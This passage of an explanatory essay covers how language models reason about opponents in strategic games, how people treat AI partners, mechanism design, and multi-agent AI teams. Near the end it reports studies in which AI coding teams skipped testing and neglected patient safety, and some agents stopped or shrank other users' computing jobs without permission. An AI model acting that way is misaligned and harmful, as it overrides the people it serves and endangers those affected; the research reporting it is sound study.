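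For their August 2026 experiment, Zhang and Sarkar therefore built four games in which each depth of reasoning, up to at least nine steps, has its own move. In one game, two players each request between 50 and 70 points and receive what they request. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than the other gets 24 bonus points, and one who asks for exactly 1 less gets 8 bonus points. A level-0 player asks for 70, level 1 asks for 68, level 2 for 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

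The four models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro. At least the first has a successor. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among them for finding the right move, first when they were given a description of the opponent's level, and then when they were given only its past moves.

| Game | Level described | Level inferred from past moves |
|---|---|---|
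| Money requests | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Five players in a ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Competing demands for a shared sum | 49–88% | Under 3% |

Sonnet had the lowest score in every game in the first column because it usually stopped one step short once the target passed four steps. Its individual best responses were correct, so it miscounted the steps rather than miscalculating them. Counting answers within one step of the target as correct, Sonnet scored at least 91% in each game.

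Some of the failures in the second column come from the scoring and don't show that the models can't read their opponents. The opponents' past moves came from the logit rule and included errors, but the answer scored as right was the best response to an opponent who never errs. In the last game, two players each demand between 1 and 20. If the demands add up to 20 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise the player with the lower demand gets 80% of it and the other gets nothing. A level-1 opponent's best demand is 19, but under the logit rule that opponent makes it only about 41% of the time and usually asks for less. Against this opponent, the answer scored as right, 18, would earn 5.9 points on average. A demand of 15 would earn 10.5, but a model that chose it to allow for the opponent's errors would get no credit.

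Something similar happened with money requests at the deepest level. In 64 of 80 trials, the models asked for 70 when the scoring required 50. Against such a noisy opponent, a request of 50 earns about 68 points on average, while a request of 70 earns 70. Asking for 70 was therefore the better move, though the models may have fallen back on it for bad reasons. The models do seem to have made a mistake against opponents who didn't reason at all. They went several steps too far, even though they had described those opponents correctly in their written reasoning.

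### What language models expect of people

The guessing results suggest that a model can play badly because it predicts that people will play more rationally than they do. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this directly by asking language models to predict the choices people had made in 9,831 problems, each offering two gambles. They compared the predictions with the simple rule of taking the gamble with the higher expected value.

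When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. The correlation was higher for larger models, rising from 0.57 for Llama 3 8B to 0.80 for Llama 3 70B. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions followed the rule much less but were also less accurate, and GPT-4 Turbo's sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were closer to what people had done.

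The results were similar when the researchers asked for the percentage of people who would choose each gamble, so the models did underestimate human error. Predicting one person's choice can also make a forecaster look too rational, even one who knows exactly how often people err. If 65% of people take the better gamble, the best guess about any one person is that he or she will take it.

People make the same mistake when they interpret what others do. In a second test, the models saw which set of objects someone had chosen and inferred what that person liked. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those people made from the same choices. A developer who checks an assistant by asking whether its view of users seems sensible may therefore miss the mistake, because the developer makes the same assumption. All five models in the study, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, are obsolete,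 so the results show a tendency to test for in newer models but don't measure how accurate those models are.

*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) repeated sixteen versions of the guessing game from earlier experiments with people, using five AI models, and collected 50 answers from each model in each version. The models had a description of their opponents. As expected, they guessed lower against a conference audience than against students, and lower against people who do well on a test of careful thinking than against people who do badly. When the target was half the average, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average guess was 0.1 against people who do well on the test and 16.6 against people who do badly.

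HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* says that the models play too cleverly and lose. The study's main evidence is that the models usually guessed lower than people had. But a good player should guess lower than the average, because the target is half or two-thirds of it. The table shows the four versions with 18 players and a known human average, and adds the number a player should have aimed for.

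| Opponents and target | People's average | Number to aim for | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, half | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Students, two-thirds | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Economics students, two-thirds | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
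| Game theory audience, two-thirds | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

Eighteen of the twenty model averages are below the human average, but only eleven are below the number to aim for. Llama 4 Maverick overestimated people every time, while GPT-4o mostly erred the other way and guessed too high even against game theorists. "Too clever" therefore fairly describes some models in some versions. The prompt also told each model that it had the same skills and intelligence as its opponents, so a low guess might reflect the role it was given as well as its prediction of how the others would play.

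The wording of the game also affected the guesses. When Alekseenko and colleagues presented it as a television show with stones in a pot, Llama's average guess was exactly 0 in ten of the sixteen versions. These five models, like those in Liu's study, now have successors.

All five models also failed to recognize an easy way to win the two-player versions of the game. The target is always below the midpoint between the two guesses, so the lower guess wins and 0 can never lose. None of the 500 answers in these versions included this reasoning. In the original experiment, 10% of students and 37% of a conference audience chose 0.

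### What people expect of AI

People also adjust their play to what they believe about their opponents. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play the two-thirds game in groups of three, first against other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The students guessed 29 on average against people and 23 against the models. The share who chose 0 rose from 4% to 15% (eleven students). Six of the eleven said the models could reason their way to 0. Four others expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0, so that all players would share the £3 prize.

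ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 both picked 50. ChatGPT's explanation was that 50 is in the middle of the range and so probably near the average. This is roughly how a level-0 player is supposed to behave.

This mistake did not hurt the students' results. With two opponents at 50, a guess of 0 makes the target 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Any guess below 50 would have won, and in this three-player game 0 beats any two opponents who pick the same positive number. The experiment therefore shows that people had false beliefs about AI systems, but it does not show that such beliefs lead to worse results.

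The drop from 29 to 23 is also uncertain, because everyone played against people first and some students may have understood the game better by the time they played against the models. In one of the four sessions, the comparison game against people was the first task. Without that session, the difference shrinks to 4.1 and is no longer statistically significant. The share of zeros still rises from 6% to 17%, but this too is uncertain with only 54 students.

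According to MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*, people judge a model's abilities as they would judge a person's. Someone who answers a hard question well can usually answer a related easier one, but that doesn't hold for language models. A good answer can therefore make a user trust the model with a task it will fail.

### When only the label says AI

If people behave differently with an AI partner, the partner's behaviour might be the cause. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) ruled this out by using only human players. In groups of three, 2,234 people bargained over 12 points for ten rounds. At least two players had to agree on a split, and anyone outside the agreement got nothing. Each player saw the other two labelled "Human" or "AI" but didn't know their own label.

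In groups with both labels, the players who appeared as AI earned about 18% less:

| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | £0.88 | £0.73 |
| Rounds in which the player was part of the deal | 88% | 84% |
| Average earnings when part of the deal | £1.00 | £0.87 |

Most of the gap came from worse terms rather than exclusion. When players labelled human faced one "human" and one "AI" opponent, they opened by offering 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". The gap also appeared in deals that all three players accepted, so guaranteeing everyone a place in the agreement wouldn't remove it.

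Some players read that the AI was acting for a person who would receive its earnings. The gap was hardly smaller for them, at £0.15 a round compared with £0.16 when the AI was supposedly independent, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a small benefit from this information. If the result carries over to real delegation, people who have an AI agent negotiate for them could get a worse deal even if the agent bargains exactly as they would.

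The experiment doesn't show why people offered less. They may have expected an AI to accept less, a belief that evidence could correct, or they may have cared less about what an AI receives, which is a preference. The gap didn't clearly shrink over ten rounds with the same partners. In the two-road experiment, by contrast, people soon learned to take the road that AI agents avoided. A driver who picks the wrong road has a longer trip that same day, while a bargainer gets no sign of a mistake when a low offer is accepted.

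### Partners that keep changing

These results create a problem for the models of human behaviour in the earlier sections, which researchers mostly estimated from people playing with people. Barak and Costa-Gomes warn that assumptions based on such data may fail once language models take part. Zhu and colleagues' best models include a separate β for how carefully a player expects the other to choose, so a designer could re-estimate that number for AI partners and keep the rest of the model. This might be enough for a guessing game, where only expectations matter, but it wouldn't be enough for bargaining if people also care less about an AI's share than about a person's.

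New data would go out of date too. In early 2024, a student who expected an AI system to choose 0 was wrong by 50. The same expectation would have been nearly right for Llama 4 Maverick, released a year later. People's habits also change, but a software update can overnight replace the AI system that millions of people interact with. Measurements of an AI agent are therefore best tied to a particular version and set of instructions, and repeated after each release.

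Another response is to learn about the partner during the interaction. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, tried to predict what an unfamiliar AI agent would do next in bargaining and price negotiations. The program had to predict whether the agent would accept an offer and, if it was the agent's turn to propose, what it would offer. It couldn't see the agent's instructions or code. The method has four steps:

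1. Collect a large set of games between known agents. Here, 13 frontier models had played about 62,000.
2. Describe each decision by the state of the game, the earlier offers and the conversation so far.
3. Have a small language model read the same situation. Ignore its answer, but record its internal activity as a further description.
4. Give all this to a prediction program, together with a few complete games by the unfamiliar agent, marked as coming from one player.

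The program can then start from how agents generally behave and adjust for what this one has done. The researchers tested it on 91 agents that students had built for a competition in December 2025. It predicted better than a large language model that received the same few games and answered directly. With 16 games per agent, using the recorded internal activity from step 3 cut the error in predicted bargaining offers by 14% and raised the accuracy score for acceptances by about 4 points. That score is the chance, in percent, that the program rates a randomly chosen accepted offer as more acceptable than a randomly chosen rejected one.

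With this approach, the designer doesn't have to decide in advance whether the partner is careless, shallow or biased. But 16 games is a lot of experience to have with a stranger, and a buyer who meets a seller's agent once has none. All 91 agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash or its lighter version and differed only in the instructions and code around the model. Shapira and colleagues therefore tested whether knowledge of some agents carries over to agents with different designs, but not whether it carries over to the next generation of models. They counted each revised version of a student team's agent as a new agent, which is probably the right way to treat a commercial agent after an update.

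## Can better rules reduce the need to model the participants?

A measurement of an AI agent can go out of date overnight, and a worker's β can change from one task to the next. The warehouse owner could avoid both problems by installing a gate that stays shut while the robot is in the short aisle. The gate protects workers equally well whether they are careless, distracted or hold false beliefs, so nobody has to find out which kind is coming.

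Economists apply the same idea to auctions and admissions. They call a set of rules a mechanism, and look for mechanisms that give good results even when participants can't predict one another.

### Making honesty the best choice

A dominant strategy is one that does at least as well as any other, whatever the other participants do. Keeping to the lane is a dominant strategy for the worker in the original warehouse game. The best-known mechanism with this property is the sealed second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Everyone submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth $10 to a bidder:

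| Highest rival bid | Profit from bidding $8 | Profit from bidding $10 | Profit from bidding $12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 | $3 | $3 | $3 |
| $9 | 0 | $1 | $1 |
| $11 | 0 | 0 | −$1 |

The bid affects whether the bidder wins but not the price, so an honest bid of $10 wins exactly when winning is profitable. If winners paid their own bids, an honest bid of $10 could never earn a profit, and the best bid would depend on a guess about the rivals' bids. Economists call a mechanism strategy-proof if honesty is a dominant strategy for everyone.

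Strategy-proofness can conflict with other aims. Rosenfeld and Hassidim (2020), in *Too smart for their own good*, describe how Israel's medical internship market moved from a truthful mechanism to an "almost" truthful but more efficient one.

### People who misreport anyway

Many admissions systems use a procedure called deferred acceptance. Applicants submit a ranking, and a computer applies to each applicant's first choice. Each programme provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest. The computer then applies to the rejected applicants' next choices, and the process repeats. An applicant whose first choice rejects them competes for their second on the same terms as if they had ranked it first. Ranking honestly is therefore a dominant strategy for applicants.

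It is usually hard to tell whether a ranking is honest, because only the applicant knows their true preferences. Israel's match for graduate programmes in psychology is an exception, because applicants could rank the same programme both with and without funding, and the funding came with no conditions. *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures* (Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, 2020) found that about a fifth of applicants either ranked the unfunded place higher or left out the funded one, even though the organisers had told them in numerous ways that honesty was safe.

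Medical students make similar mistakes. In *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) gave 1,714 of them a paid matching task just after they had gone through the real American match for hospital training posts, and 23% misreported their preferences. These rates are higher than the rate of harm, since an applicant with no chance of funding loses nothing by not asking for it. But a designer who assumes that everyone in a strategy-proof system reports honestly will misread what many participants want.

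Some of the distrust is reasonable. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) recounts that the American match once told applicants that honesty was in their interest when its procedure did not guarantee this. Google made a similar false claim about its advertising auction. Both claims were apparently genuine mistakes, and participants could not easily check them.

### Obviously the best choice

Bidders can also fail to see why honesty is best. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, gives an exact test for whether a dominant strategy is easy to recognise:

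1. Take the strategy and some alternative, and find the first moment when they call for different actions.
2. Work out the worst result that could follow from the strategy and the best that could follow from the alternative.
3. If the alternative's best result is never better than the strategy's worst, for any alternative, the strategy is obviously dominant.

In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. A bidder who values the item at $10 gets nothing by quitting at $6, and can't do worse by staying in until $10. Once the price passes $10, staying in can only lose money or gain nothing, so stopping at $10 passes the test.

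Bidding honestly in the sealed auction is not obviously dominant. If the item is worth $10 to the bidder, a bid of $11 might win it for $2, while an honest bid of $10 might lose, so the best result of bidding $11 beats the worst result of bidding honestly. To see that $10 is still the better bid, the bidder has to compare the bids case by case and notice that whenever $11 would win at $2, $10 would too. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when someone who can't reason this way could still recognise it as dominant.

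Li tested this with 144 students in groups of four. Half the groups bid in sealed auctions and half in ascending ones. In another task, four money prizes went to players in order of a random priority score. The players either all submitted rankings in advance or took turns picking from the remaining prizes. The best strategy was to rank or pick the largest prize first.

| | All at once | Step by step |
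|---|---|---|
| Auction: average error in the deciding bid, rounds 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Auction: the same, rounds 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Prizes: games with a wrong outcome | 36% | 7% |
| Prizes, played once for 12 times the money | 40% | 8% |

(The deciding bid is the second-highest, and the last row comes from 404 other people.)

The errors in the sealed auction were large compared with the roughly $4 a winner could expect to make if everyone bid correctly. In the task with prizes, 29% of rankings contained a mistake, even though the players could see what each prize was worth.

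Level-k models don't predict this difference. Reporting honestly is a best response whatever a player believes about the others, so a player at level 1 or above would never misreport in either format. Li's simulations suggest that the usual versions of quantal response equilibrium predict larger errors in the ascending auction, the opposite of what happened. So Li needed a different model of human limits to explain why one strategy-proof rule works better than another.

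That model may not explain the auctions correctly either. *Obviousness around the clock* reports a replication that separated the features of the ascending auction. In some versions, bidders committed to a bid in advance and then watched the price rise as their bid was carried out automatically. According to Li's theory, deciding while the price rises should make the difference, but it had no significant effect. Almost all the improvement came from the feedback bidders saw. The replication covered only the auctions, so it doesn't challenge the result with the prizes.

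The test also has theoretical limits. Marek Pycia and Peter Troyan point out that if White can force a win in chess, the winning strategy is obviously dominant, although no human player could find it. Many useful procedures have no obviously strategy-proof version. Li proves this for top trading cycles, a standard way for three or more people to exchange indivisible goods such as houses. Other researchers proved it for deferred acceptance under some priorities, so a designer can't always use an obviously strategy-proof procedure in the kind of market where students and doctors misreport.

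Rules that are obviously strategy-proof also require less trust. In the sealed auction, a dishonest auctioneer could invent a rival bid just below the winner's, and a bidder who suspects this has reason to bid less than $10. In the ascending auction, stopping at $10 is still best even if some rivals are fake. This matters for AI agents as well as people, because even an agent that reasons perfectly may be unable to check the auctioneer's software.

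### When the design depends on how far people think

For many goals, no satisfactory mechanism has dominant strategies at all. In an invented example, a buyer's value for an item and a seller's cost could each be anything from 0 to 100. Both name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between the two. Suppose the item is worth 70 to the buyer and costs the seller 40, so they should trade. If level-0 traders name prices at random, higher levels behave as follows:

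| Both traders reason at | Buyer offers | Seller asks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 46.7 | 60.0 | No trade |
| Level 2 | 57.8 | 48.9 | Trade at 53.3 |

Whether this mechanism works for them depends on how many steps they reason, which the designer can't see.

In 2019 Geoffroy de Clippel, Rene Saran and Roberto Serrano studied what a designer can achieve with a mechanism that has to work at every level above 0. They found that any achievable outcome must satisfy almost the same conditions as it would with fully rational players. This is because, if the mechanism works at every level, a seller with a cost of 40 can copy what a seller with a cost of 60 would do and get what that seller would get. If copying is attractive, the seller will do it and the mechanism will fail. The designer therefore still has to make honesty worthwhile, even when participants reason shallowly.

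But a mechanism that meets those conditions may still fail, because its success also depends on what level-0 players do, such as whether they tell the truth. The designer therefore still needs a model of behaviour.

Vincent Crawford studied bilateral trade where the designer can't observe the traders' levels and can use only mechanisms that make honesty a best response at each level. He found that a fixed price is typically best. At a price of 50, the buyer and seller above trade whatever their levels, because accepting a good price is a dominant strategy. But a buyer with a value of 90 and a seller with a cost of 60 don't trade, because the price is below the seller's cost. The traders therefore miss some good deals, but they don't have to predict each other.

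### Participants who share what they know

Kárný and Guy took another approach in the book that followed the 2010 workshop. Their rules specify what limited participants should share with their neighbours (other participants who deal with some of the same things), so that nobody has to guess what a neighbour believes or wants.

Each participant has two probability distributions. One is its model *m(o|a)*, the probability that action *a* leads to outcome *o*. The other is an ideal *I*, which expresses preferences by giving high probabilities to the actions and outcomes the participant would like to see. The participant then chooses the strategy that brings what it expects to happen as close as possible to the ideal, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a single decision, it takes each action with probability

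$$s(a) \propto I(a)\,\exp\left(-\sum_o m(o|a)\log\frac{m(o|a)}{I(o|a)}\right)$$

This has the same form as the logit rule with habits, with the ideal in place of the habit.

Neighbours exchange the parts of their models and ideals that concern what they have in common. Each participant uses its own model to fill any gaps in what it receives, then combines the distributions and recalculates its strategy. A weighted average is a natural way to combine the distributions because it has the smallest average divergence from them.

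Suppose a robot that is new to an area estimates that the worker cuts across 10% of the time, and a neighbouring robot that knows the area estimates 40%. If the new robot gives its neighbour's estimate three quarters of the weight, its own estimate rises to 32.5%. Suppose also that its ideal favours neither aisle and assigns a probability of 59% to a fast trip, 40% to a slow one and 1% to a blocked one. The short aisle is blocked if the worker cuts across and fast otherwise, and the long aisle is always slow. The new robot's probability of taking the short aisle then falls from 58% to 42%. It can combine ideals in the same way, for instance if its neighbour's ideal assigns a blocked trip a probability below 1%.

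With this scheme, participants don't have to work through an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs, and no central computer has to solve everyone's problem. However, the weights are a simple model of how reliable each neighbour is, and somebody has to choose them. The scheme also gives a competitor no reason to report honestly, and averaging doesn't correct an error that all the neighbours share. It suits cooperative machines better than people, who seldom have a probability distribution to share.

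### AI teams with a shared goal

Teams of AI agents can neglect something that any one of them would have handled alone, even when they can share information easily and have no conflict of interest. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model. The comparison covered five models, with about 30 runs per model in each arrangement.

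In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch 95% of cases, and the budget was an average of $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 to meet the safety goal, but the budget covered only 14. In the other task, the agents built a program that recommended news articles, and the most viewed articles were mostly misinformation.

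The teams usually sacrificed more safety than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but only 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. In the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so the size of the gap in one task was a poor predictor of its size in the other.

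Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the teams worked. The table shows the gain in safety over the basic team, in percentage points across all five models:

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| One coder as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document from the manager | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

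Only combining a lead with a document worked reliably, and even that left part of the gap in the news task. The lead helped greatly in the sepsis task but hardly at all in the news task. In the sepsis task, the group chat raised Mythos Preview's score by 54 points but lowered Opus 4.6's by 3. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, and neither did telling all coders that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety.

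The likely cause is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency psychologists have observed in bystanders to leave helping to someone else. Coders in the sepsis teams often finished their own part without running the complete program on real data, and those who saw it miss patients were less likely to fix it. Three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents: whether any agent tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to repair it. The lead seems to work by making one agent responsible for these steps, and the document by making everyone more cautious. In the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, so something else must have caused most of it.

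These scores are measured against the single agent's balance between safety and cost. That balance isn't necessarily the right one, and with sepsis the combined arrangement exceeded it. All the models came from one developer, and newer ones have since replaced them.

### One agent each, or one for everyone

The coders had the same goal, but agents that work for different people usually don't. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied 77 scenarios in four settings where people share something limited: a computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. They compared one agent that served everybody with teams in which each person had their own agent, using up to five models. With Claude Opus 5, the results in three of the settings were:

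| Setting and score | One agent for everyone | One agent each, with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of finished jobs, % of the best possible | 64 | 30 |
| Software queue: value of merged changes, % of the best possible | 92 | 81 |
| Clinic: urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked, % | 84 | 71 |

In the fourth setting, one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent fulfilled it about twice as often as the teams did.

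The teams failed for different reasons. With the computing budget, many agents never did anything. When the team grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Some GPT and Qwen agents instead stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission, 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a group could score well even when its agents treated individual users badly.

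The clinic's agents often had the information they needed but offered a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Messages didn't help there. Opus 5 teams that could use only the shared calendar and notes succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 69.5% for teams that could also send messages. In the group orders, the request nearly always went to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often hadn't read it yet.

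Each failure needed its own remedy. In the computing-budget task, teams did better with a lead who ranked jobs by value, and groups of four and eight then outperformed the single agent. In the clinic, three instructions, including one to offer urgent patients only same-day visits, raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. The single agent scored 84.3% without those instructions, so comparing it with the instructed team favours the team.

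Letting only a lead check out made almost no difference to group orders. When Paliskara and colleagues reran orders in which Opus 5 teams had ignored the request, 45.5% succeeded with no change and 47.4% succeeded with this rule. But when the software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% succeeded. Like the warehouse gate, this second rule works without any estimate of how attentive the agent is.

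Using one agent for everyone avoids many of these failures, but the agent has to weigh one user's interests against another's, which the delivery robot did badly with Ana and Ben. An auction would let users show how much they value a shared resource. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) discusses auctions as a fair way to divide resources among AI agents. But if people bid with their own money, the auction will favour richer users.

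### Who does the modelling?

Good rules reduce how much the participants need to know about each other, but the designer still has to know how participants fail. Li's test assumes a person who can't reason case by case, and a fixed price has to suit the traders who are likely to turn up. Paliskara and colleagues looked for the causes of failure in records of what the agents had done. This can take a lot of computation. Running 74 of their scenarios once with a team of Opus 5 agents uses about 3.4 billion tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes.

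Leaving the work of modelling participants to the designer is worthwhile when many strangers use the same system briefly, since one careful study can replace thousands of poor guesses. It also helps when participants change often. If honesty is the dominant strategy under a rule, a new AI model has the same reason to be honest as the old one, although the new model's behaviour still needs testing. A checkout that waits for unread messages to be read also doesn't need a profile of anybody's weaknesses, which someone could use against them.

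The designer's mistakes, however, affect everyone at once, as when the American match gave all its applicants the same wrong advice. A designer also needs the authority to set the rules. A public road or a workspace shared by several companies may have nobody who can appoint a lead or install a gate, so each participant still has to predict what the others will do.
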